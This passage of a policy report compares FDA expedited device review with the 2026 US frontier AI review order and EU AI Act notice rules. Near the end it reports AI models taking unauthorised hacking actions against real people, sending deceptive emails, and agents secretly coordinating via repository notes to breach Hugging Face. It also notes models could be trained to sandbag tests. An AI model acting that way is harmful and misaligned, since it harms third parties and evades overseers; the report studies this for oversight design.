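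The maker can then hold short, focused discussions with FDA staff, agree on the design of a clinical trial, and plan which data to collect before and after approval. Its applications also get priority. By 30 June 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 designations and authorised 210 of the designated devices for sale, according to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*. Many of the others are probably still in development.

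Early contact with the FDA can raise or lower the standard of evidence. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Breakthrough Devices Around the World* (2026), warns clients that closer FDA involvement can lead to stricter demands for evidence and more complex trials. But the FDA can also relax what it expects from a trial. In 2024, more than half of the breakthrough devices that reached the market did so through the 510(k) route, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026). This is odd because that route requires a device to be substantially equivalent to an older product. A device might qualify as a breakthrough for some reason other than new technology, but the FDA rarely publishes its reason.

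Ong, Ly and Redberg (2020), as reported by RAPS, studied 230 high-risk devices approved from 2005 to 2015, when priority review was a separate programme. The breakthrough programme has since replaced it. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, looked for features that predict recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* gives a recent figure for ordinary 510(k) devices.

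| Devices | Number with recalls | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough devices authorised by mid-2025, all routes | 17 of 160 (10.6%) | Stanford Law School |
| 510(k) devices cleared 2008–2023, except plastic surgery | 5,158 of 45,182 (11.4%) | *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* |
| High-risk devices, priority review, 2005–2015 | 18 of 29 (62.1%) | RAPS |
| High-risk devices, standard review, 2005–2015 | 60 of 201 (29.9%) | RAPS |
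| High-risk treatment devices, 2014–2023 | 68 of 193 (35.2%) | Mooghali and colleagues |

The recall figure for breakthrough devices is close to that for ordinary 510(k) devices, even though the breakthrough group includes some high-risk products. Only one of the 17 devices had a Class I recall. Stanford Law School suggests the figure may deserve attention. More recalls will probably follow, because many breakthrough devices are very new.

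The priority review figures look worse, though they include only 29 priority devices. Priority reviews took longer than standard ones on average, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive, so haste is not an obvious explanation. New and complicated devices may take longer to review and fail more often, as seems to happen with drugs.

Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that Mooghali and colleagues found no significant link between breakthrough status and recalls. Most recalls (71.7%) had causes that predated approval, such as a design fault, but makers began the recalls a median of 2.6 years after approval. The main trials had typically followed patients for only 6 to 9 months. Reviewers may therefore have had little chance of finding many of these faults, however long they spent on the application.

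Federal law protects makers from many state lawsuits over devices with premarket approval, apparently even after an expedited review. Johnson (2026), in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?*, argues that regulators should not combine expedited review with this protection, because the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to manage risks that a quicker review might miss. Some AI proposals offer developers legal protection in return for openness. If a regulator added faster review to that offer, it would weaken both the review and the threat of lawsuits.

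### Injury reports that only the FDA could read

The main public record of device problems is MAUDE, an FDA database that doctors, hospitals and researchers search for reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. From 1997 to 2019, the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let manufacturers with an exemption leave certain events out of MAUDE and instead send the agency a spreadsheet of them every few months.

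The programme began as a way to save time. After scandals over unreported device problems, companies faced criminal penalties, and thousands of reports began to arrive each month. In *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, told KFF Health News that about 15 people reviewed the reports and that reading so many similar ones was "mind-numbing". With a spreadsheet, staff could quickly look for new problems or a sudden rise in familiar ones. Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the FDA had granted 108 exemptions, all for well-known problems that were often already on the product's label.

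The FDA published the list of exempt devices at first, but later stopped. In June 2019, after the KFF Health News investigation, it finally released the reports, which described 5.7 million incidents. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* counts 2.4 million reports about blood glucose meters, 2.1 million about dental implants and nearly half a million about breast implants. Many of the problems were minor, such as a meter that arrived damaged.

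Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, were a more serious case because a patient can bleed to death if a stapler fails to seal a large blood vessel. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000. The public record therefore held less than 1% of the reports. After a stapler locked during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the public record and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

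The hidden database also contained reports of 176 deaths, although makers were supposed to report nearly all deaths publicly. The rules made an exception for some heart valves, which accounted for two-thirds of these deaths. KFF Health News found that makers seemed to have corrected only eight of the other 59 reports.

The FDA had all of this information, so by the standards of the proposed AI exchange, the makers had disclosed it. But doctors couldn't use it to choose a safer product, and a sales representative could show them the public record as if it were complete. The secrecy may also have reduced the pressure on the FDA. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said he had never heard of the programme. In 2004 S. Lori Brown, then an FDA official, published an article on stapler injuries that mentioned more than 5,100 reports from the programme's first 28 months of stapler data. The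 FDA had held reports for well over a decade when it began its review of stapler safety, after the 2019 investigation. By October 2021 it had moved staplers into a stricter category. It might eventually have acted without the publicity.

The raw number of reports doesn't show how dangerous a device is. About a tenth of Americans have diabetes, and most of them use a glucose meter several times a day, so even a reliable meter would produce many reports. To compare staplers, a surgeon would also need to know how often hospitals use each one. Still, outsiders can ask for usage figures only if they know there is a problem.

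Summary reporting continues in a more open form. Makers can combine malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries, in a public report. More than 5,600 types of device are eligible, and a report of 156 events still appears as one entry with a note giving the total. An AI regulator could be more open than this without revealing trade secrets, by publishing the number, type and severity of incidents for each model while keeping the developer's training methods confidential.

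### The Pre-Cert pilot

In July 2017 the FDA began the Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. A company would let the FDA inspect its development practices in return for a lighter review of its medical software, if the FDA judged those practices good enough. Some low-risk products might need no review before release. The company would then monitor its products in use and share the results.

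*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA's final report, describes the inspections, in which staff met engineers, security specialists, clinical staff and customer service teams in person and remotely. FDA staff also collected 250 possible measures of performance, such as defects, complaints and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a bad release). The FDA learned more from these measures than from companies' written procedures.

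The agency then tested whether an inspection could replace part of a product review. It first had reviewers look again at applications it had already decided, with a summary of the company's inspection in place of some of the usual software documents. Short summaries caused the most trouble because they raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who hadn't seen an inspection. The FDA concluded that reviewers needed either a full report or a statement that the company had passed, which they would not be expected to examine further.

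The FDA compared real applications with mock ones prepared under the new approach. Every real product still went through the ordinary review, so the pilot can't show whether lighter review leads to more harm.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and gave several reasons, most of them legal:

- It couldn't require the companies to provide anything beyond what the law already demanded. They volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.
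- It had too few products to study. Federal law requires special permission to put identical questions to ten or more organisations, which kept the pilot to nine, and the FDA could formally use the approach only for De Novo applications.
- A De Novo decision sets the rules for later devices of the same kind. Any special terms for an inspected company would also have covered equivalent products from companies that the FDA had never inspected.

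The FDA decided that it needed a new law. At least one expert had warned the agency about this early on and felt vindicated, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

New legal powers would not have solved every problem. The FDA found that inspecting a company could not replace separate checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products. It also wasn't ready to say which low-risk products could safely skip review. The first inspections had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support a decision.

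An AI regulator would probably run into the same limits. A developer can have excellent engineers and good security and still train a model that is unexpectedly good at hacking. But the FDA found that some information about how a company works could be reused for several products. Reviewers could check it once and spend their time on what is specific to each product, much as the nuclear regulator's staff do with an approved topical report.

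### Approving changes in advance

A company that sells AI software may want to retrain it every few months, but the FDA has traditionally required a new application for each significant change. In December 2022, in the same law that tightened accelerated approval, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve planned changes in advance if the maker submits them in a predetermined change control plan.

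Suppose a company sells software that detects 90% of collapsed lungs on X-rays. The company wants to retrain it later for other brands of scanner.

1. In its application for the original software, the company describes the planned change, including which scanners it will add.
2. It sets out a protocol for making the change. This covers the training data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks and how users will hear about the update. For example, the new version might have to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs in 1,000 fresh images, with no more false alarms than before.
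3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the change and explains how the protocol will control the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the software. If it authorises both, the company has to follow the plan.
5. The company retrains the software and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another FDA review, and keeps a record of what it did. If it fails, the company can't release it under the plan.

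The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan. The company would need a new authorisation before releasing a version that also detects pneumonia, because that is a major change in what the product is for. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness also need a new authorisation, and releasing any of these changes without one breaks the law. The company can make a trivial change, such as moving a button, and just record it. Lowering the 90% pass mark would change the plan itself, so the company would generally have to go back to the FDA.

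An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it with a change plan in February 2020, under its existing powers. The agency finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices only at the end of 2024, so there has been little time to see how updates made under these plans perform. Two recent studies of AI-device recalls do not separate products that have a plan from those that don't. One of them also leaves out software updates that the maker didn't label as recalls, so it could miss a bad update that the maker fixed with another update.

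Of all the medical programmes, this one comes closest to the proposed exchange. The maker says what it will change before it trains the new version, and if that version passes the test, the maker can release it without waiting for a review. The regulator gives up its chance to examine the result, but it chooses the test before anyone knows the score. The protocol has to limit the number of attempts, or the maker could keep retraining until a version happened to pass. It should also compare every version with the original. If each update may be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could reduce detection from 90% to 85%.

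Such a plan suits software with one job and a measurable target. A frontier developer could use one, with tests agreed in advance, for limited updates such as a better filter for dangerous requests. Writing one for a new training run would be much harder, because the developer can't list all the abilities the model may gain.

### Recalls of AI devices

The FDA has cleared at least 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, so many had little or no testing on patients.

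*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices to FDA recall records in November 2024. Sixty (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Most of the recalls (109) involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. Makers began 79 of the 182 (43%) within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices.

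That comparison exaggerates how early the problems appear, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues' estimates that allow for short follow-up imply that about 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year and 8.2% within five. Roughly two-fifths of the five-year risk still falls in the first year, so faults do tend to appear early.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% range 1.6 to 4.7). Validation could mean a trial or just a test on existing patient data. Products from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. These companies may also sell more units, which would give users more chances to find a fault, and the study did not adjust for sales.

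*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a largely overlapping group of 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024.

| Type of device | Number with recalls |
|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 13 of 505 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 17 of 218 (7.8%) |
| No information on whether there was a study | 13 of 180 (7.2%) |
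| Software alone | 14 of 664 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 29 of 239 (12.1%) |

The threefold difference between devices with and without a clinical study shrinks once other features are taken into account. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, Ren and colleagues estimate a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without. The ranges around both figures are wide and overlap heavily. Clinical testing probably helps, but we can't say by how much. *PROACTIVE-AI* describes a program that predicts recalls, relying most heavily on the number of patients in a device's trials. It uses Lee and colleagues' data, so it can't independently confirm their result.

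The clearest difference in recalls of AI devices is between software alone and software combined with hardware. Many of the recalls involve machines such as scanners, while only 2.1% of the pure software products, which are most like AI models, had a recall. The software products may be safer, or their makers may fix faults through ordinary updates. A wrong answer from software can also be harder to notice than a broken machine, because a doctor who misses a tumour may never learn that the software missed it too.

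Recalls can also take a long time to finish. In Lee's study, 108 of the 182 were still unresolved when the study ended, and 20 of these had been open for more than three years. Government auditors concluded in GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) that the FDA doesn't have enough staff to oversee recalls.

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require tests on patients before clearance or grant clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. An AI regulator could copy the second idea by letting a developer release a model for six months and renewing permission only if the developer supplies data from its use. A developer whose study was late would lose the right to keep selling the model, whereas under accelerated approval a drug company can go on selling while its trial runs late. But this would work only for models that stay on the developer's own computers.

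## The United States review of frontier AI models in 2026

The FDA can keep a drug or a high-risk device off the market until the maker satisfies the agency. In 2026 the US government began reviewing frontier AI models before release, but without comparable power to block them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, includes two parts of the proposed exchange: a developer can contact the government while a model is still in development, and the review that follows is short. But every developer that takes part gets the same terms, so the short review is not a reward for early contact.

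### From testing agreements to an order

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement with CAISI in 2024, the first companies to do so. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had completed about 40 evaluations by then. Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Such versions help the testers because a model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it. The 2024 agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests, according to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling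 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The White House took more interest in testing after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The British government's AI Security Institute found that the model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for oversight. By early May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

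Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubted that the president had the legal power to make vetting compulsory. They looked at three laws, including the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry in the interests of national defence, and thought none was a stable basis for it. They suggested a voluntary test in the two or three weeks before release. They argued that developers would agree to it because no company wants to have skipped a government test just before a wave of cyberattacks, and because a voluntary system might prevent a compulsory one. If Ball and Frazier are right, developers have reasons to cooperate even if the government doesn't offer a faster review.

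Fortune (2026) reports that Trump postponed a May signing ceremony for a similar order because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead. When he signed the final version less than two weeks later, the voluntary review had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called this the industry's latest victory.

Using the invented numbers from the earlier detection formula, cutting the review from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of finding a given fault from 99% to 78%. Developers gave up nothing in return for the cut. A government that later wanted to trade speed for early disclosure could offer to cut at most 30 more days, from a review that developers can decline anyway.

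### How section 3 works

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process to test how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model is capable enough to be covered.

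Suppose the developer that trains its model from March to June takes part. In May it can ask the government whether the unfinished model will count as covered. If so, it can give officials access to the finished model in July, for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and keep the model secure. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early to strengthen their defences. The partners might receive it in August, and the public later.

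The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, although some news reports describe them as the month before public release. A developer can still change or withhold a model if a partner finds a serious fault, so the partners' use can serve as a second test. The order sets no minimum length for either stage, so a review of "up to 30 days" could last only five.

The last part of section 3 bars officials from using the section to create a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit. So on paper, a developer may release its model on day 31 whatever the reviewers think, which comes close to release by default.

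The clause on models under development is the closest the order comes to early disclosure. A developer that asks in May learns whether the government wants to see its model, but asking early does not shorten the review in July. The answer still helps the developer plan its launch. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that companies wanted this clarity early.

But the developer probably can't get a firm answer before training, because an untrained model can't be tested for hacking ability. An earlier federal rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the training run, and a developer knows the size of the run before it starts. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that size is a poor measure of danger, partly because it leaves out the training that follows the main run. She would use a published figure as a first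 screen and then test for dangerous abilities. The order relies on the tests alone. They are probably a better guide to which models are dangerous, but relying on them makes it harder to include disclosure before training.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally limit what a company can supply to foreigners, but these led Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans as well. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days, so it must have ended around the start of July. Businesses that had built products on the models found out without warning that the government could cut off their access.

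OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. It had planned a general release, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that officials approved access customer by customer, and De Mooy counts roughly 100 approved organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general release as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to go ahead.

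Neither episode followed the process in section 3, because officials hadn't finished the framework. The government intervened after Anthropic had released Fable. It restricted GPT-5.6 just as trusted partners were getting access, when the 30 days under the order should have been ending.

### The August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. The next day it went through the framework with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but didn't publish it. The public knows about its contents mainly from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account.

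| Question | Order of 2 June | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count? | Those above a secret threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| What about open models? | No mention | Excluded |
| When does the developer make contact? | It can ask about models under development | Officials prefer to receive models as close to release as possible |
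| Who is in charge? | The NSA director decides which models count | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
| How is the model protected? | Confidentiality and security rules, to be written | High-security storage, limited access for employees and detailed logs |

Officials have a good reason to prefer nearly finished models, since tests on a half-trained model may reveal little about the final one. But this preference moves the system further from early disclosure. If reviewers first see a model in the final month, the developer has already spent the money on training, and fixing a fault will cost more than it would have earlier.

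It isn't clear whose employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the phrase to mean the developer's own staff, who then couldn't use the model freely during the review. That rule would be significant, because companies often use their strongest models internally for months before release. The phrase could also refer to government staff, in which case the limit would be an ordinary security measure.

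Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. A review before release matters more for them than for closed models, because nobody can recall published weights. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that open models increase competition and strengthen cyber defence. The exclusion makes little difference to the open models that worry Washington most, because they come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review.

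The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would help explain why Anthropic declined to give its latest model to the British institute in September. If the framework discourages such sharing, we can learn something about American policy from the refusal, but very little about the model.

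### The autumn accord and changes at CAISI

By autumn the administration had turned to promises from the companies. On 29 September the leaders of the largest companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, apparently the accord that Anthropic cited when it explained its work with METR. They agreed to keep controls that make their models behave as intended, and to have outside auditors check them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the agreement mentions no penalties, and that companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private.

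Trump also told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It remains the industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, even though the order gives the main decision to the NSA.

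The center was poorly equipped to do that work. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reports that the center had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The story puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, lower than Third Way's figure and about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political leaders could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

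### Is the review voluntary?

The review is legally voluntary. An executive order can't create penalties or a licensing system unless Congress has already granted the power, and section 3 of this order disclaims any licence. The administration describes its approach in the same way. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

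Critics on both the left and the right argue that the government has created a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bases its case on the order of events. The government took Anthropic's models off the market in mid-June. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a limited launch that it plainly didn't want, then waited for clearance before the full release. On this view, no single step amounted to a licence, but every developer could now see what might happen if it refused.

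The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. A drug company at least knows that the FDA normally wants a well-controlled trial. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told 高 that once the White House decides a model is a security risk, the company cannot realistically refuse.

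OpenAI's limited launch lasted 12 days until clearance, and Anthropic's shutdown lasted 19. If delay were the only consideration and every lost day did equal harm, a developer should accept a guaranteed 12-day delay only if it thought refusal carried at least a 63% chance of a 19-day shutdown. But a day of shutdown was worse, because Anthropic had to take a product away from paying customers, while OpenAI could still serve its partners during the preview. A developer might therefore accept the delay at a much lower risk of shutdown. OpenAI might also have wanted to keep government contracts, or have shared the government's concerns about security.

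The critics seem right that companies were under pressure in the summer, since a company cannot easily decline a request from a government that has just shut down a competitor's product. It is less certain that the pressure will last, because both episodes came before the framework existed. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Better evidence that companies can decline would be a developer that refused a review, released a powerful closed model and suffered no consequences, but no such case is publicly known.

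The threat of export controls makes it risky for a developer to disclose nothing, as inspections do for firms in Kaplow and Shavell's model, so a government can get access to AI models without offering faster approval. But those firms know which rule they might have broken. An AI developer that can't tell what would trigger a shutdown may hand over its model and still say as little as possible about what worries its staff.

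De Mooy would reduce the uncertainty by setting a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials cite a specific legal power to restrict it and explain why. This default would be less dangerous here than if the reviewer had no other powers, because the government has already shown that it can use export controls. Officials would still feel pressure to decide before day 30, and the studies of drug deadlines suggest that decisions made just before a deadline are the most worrying.

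### Who has read the rules

The order requires the benchmark to be kept secret, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", according to Fortune (2026).

Publishing the tests themselves could teach attackers new methods, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape the review. But the government plans to share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", so companies with a motive to evade it may learn it, while outsiders who might check it are kept from seeing it. De Mooy suggests a compromise from export law, where the government has long published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods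 classified.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. Companies that the White House didn't invite to the August meetings learned about it from the news. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

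A company that knows the rules can run the relevant tests itself, choose a realistic launch date and avoid building a feature that would cause trouble. A newcomer that reaches the frontier next year might learn only weeks before launch that its model is covered. Smaller developers also told Nolan that customers may come to prefer models that seem "government-approved", a status that developers of open models have no clear way to obtain.

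But the review also burdens companies, and so far that burden falls on the leaders. A company with a weaker or open model can launch without a 30-day wait, which helps it catch up. The established companies gain overall if the knowledge and the apparent approval help them more than the delay hurts them, but outsiders can't work that out without seeing the framework. The government could easily remove the advantage from secrecy by publishing everything except the tests.

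The choice of trusted partners creates a second advantage, because a bank or software company with early access can repair its systems or build a product before its competitors. The government has published no criteria for choosing partners. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives only one political party early access before an election, which no public rule would prevent.

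The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the standards institute NIST, CAISI's parent, publish criteria based on what a partner does. It also objects that the NSA director both helps set the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, and that nobody is in a position to catch a mistake. It recommends that research centres the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Agencies would still make the final decision, which limits how independent the result could be.

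### Thirty days and the pace of release

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. If all four had gone through a full 30-day review, the reviews would have totalled 120 days over a 49-day period, so an average of two or three Google models would have been under review at once. If OpenAI and Anthropic released models at the same pace, the average across the three companies would be about seven. The actual load would be lighter because some of these models are probably too weak or too similar to an earlier one to need a full review. The framework's definitions, as reported, don't settle which models need one.

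Overlapping reviews needn't reduce the number of releases. If the government had enough testers, each model would come out a month later, but the gaps between releases would stay the same. The order provides no new money for testers, whereas the FDA's deadlines came with fees to pay for more reviewers. Without extra staff, either models would wait in a queue, which the government can't enforce for long under a voluntary system, or each would get less testing.

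The pace also limits what the developer can learn from a review. At Google's rate, the next model would be ready about two weeks after the last, when testers were still halfway through their work. Their findings could lead to a quick fix in the next model's safeguards but would come too late to affect its training. Early disclosure might be more useful here than a longer review. If reviewers knew in January that four related models were due in the autumn, they could prepare one set of tests for all of them and spend each review on what had changed.

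### Have the reviews found or fixed anything?

Very little public evidence shows whether the review made the models safer. The clearest sign of a fix is Fortune's report that the government worked with Anthropic to "fortify security" before Fable and Mythos returned, but Fortune didn't report what was wrong or what changed. Anthropic had already released Fable when the government acted, and the correction was made while export controls kept the models off the market, so it can't count as a success for voluntary review. No public account describes what officials examined in the 12 days before they cleared GPT-5.6, or whether OpenAI changed anything.

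Published tests from Britain give some idea of what a reviewer can find. In July the AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and a version of GPT-5.6 on hacking tasks. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, so ordinary users might never see this behaviour. It traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours.

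The benchmark in the order measures how well a model can hack, but the British tests revealed a tendency to attack targets that nobody had chosen. A review that measured only ability could miss this tendency. American reviewers may have seen the same behaviour and judged it acceptable with the safeguards on, so the British results don't prove that they missed something.

Some of the most serious known failures of 2026 happened before anyone had reviewed the models involved. OpenAI's security researchers traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to early May. Agents evaluating an unreleased model had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and over time they shared partial exploits and divided up the work. Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's service during a test, after a contractor accidentally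 left it with internet access. A review in the month before release comes too late to prevent accidents like these. A filing before training, describing how the developer would isolate its models during testing, might have helped if a reviewer had spotted the weakness. This is a stronger argument for early disclosure than the forecasts of a model's abilities.

Government testing carries the same risk, as the British institute discovered. The institute has started to build stricter network controls and live monitoring. The American framework reportedly includes secure storage and detailed logs, which are sensible for the same reason.

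Within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy. Congress began asking why in August, and the center had still not resumed publishing in November. De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. This would not reveal hacking methods or trade secrets. With a few years of such figures and a record of later incidents, researchers could begin to study whether models cleared in a hurry caused more trouble afterwards, as Carpenter and his colleagues did for drugs.

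## European rules and American proposals for AI

Under Executive Order 14409, American developers choose whether to submit a model for review, and officials prefer to see it shortly before release. European law already requires earlier notice, and in 2026 companies, think tanks and members of Congress proposed mandatory schemes for the United States. These approaches differ in whether disclosure is voluntary, how early it happens, what the developer gets in return, and whether the reviewer can stop a release.

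### Europe's notice before training

The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, though *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the developer can contest this presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

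The imaginary developer from earlier, which trains a model with 10²⁷ operations from March to June, would pass the 10²⁵ threshold on the second day of training at a steady pace. But once it commits to the plan in January, it knows that the run will pass the threshold, so the notice is due before training starts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise tells companies to notify the Commission when they are developing such a model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left this duty unchanged.

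Europe therefore already has a compulsory form of pre-training disclosure, and the developer gets nothing in return. However, the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, and doesn't need to include a test plan, stopping conditions or a forecast of the model's hacking skills. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer for refusing.

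The July amendments include a rule that could make voluntary disclosure more honest. They give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees AI, new powers over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can send the company a "simple request" for information. The company can ignore the request, but the office can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. The office can also close an investigation in return for binding promises, and reopen it if the company gave incomplete or misleading information.

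A regulator running the proposed exchange could adopt both rules. Filing in January would remain voluntary, but a developer that misdescribed its training data would lose its faster review and risk a fine. The penalty would have to cover only facts the developer knew when it filed, because developers would stop making forecasts if they could be punished for honest ones that turned out wrong.

### Sandboxes and the Code of Practice

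In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Suppose a small company is building facial recognition software that by law an outside body must assess before sale. The company agrees a plan with the national authority and tests the software, and the authority writes an exit report on the results. Under Article 57 of the Act, the outside body must take this report into account, with the aim of speeding up its assessment to a reasonable extent. The authorities also can't fine a company under the Act if it follows their guidance in good faith.

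This is close to the proposed exchange, since the company volunteers early contact and may get a quicker review. But it would do little for a frontier model, because Europe doesn't require an outside assessment of the model itself, so there is no review to shorten. Even for uses the Act calls high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, companies mostly check their own compliance.

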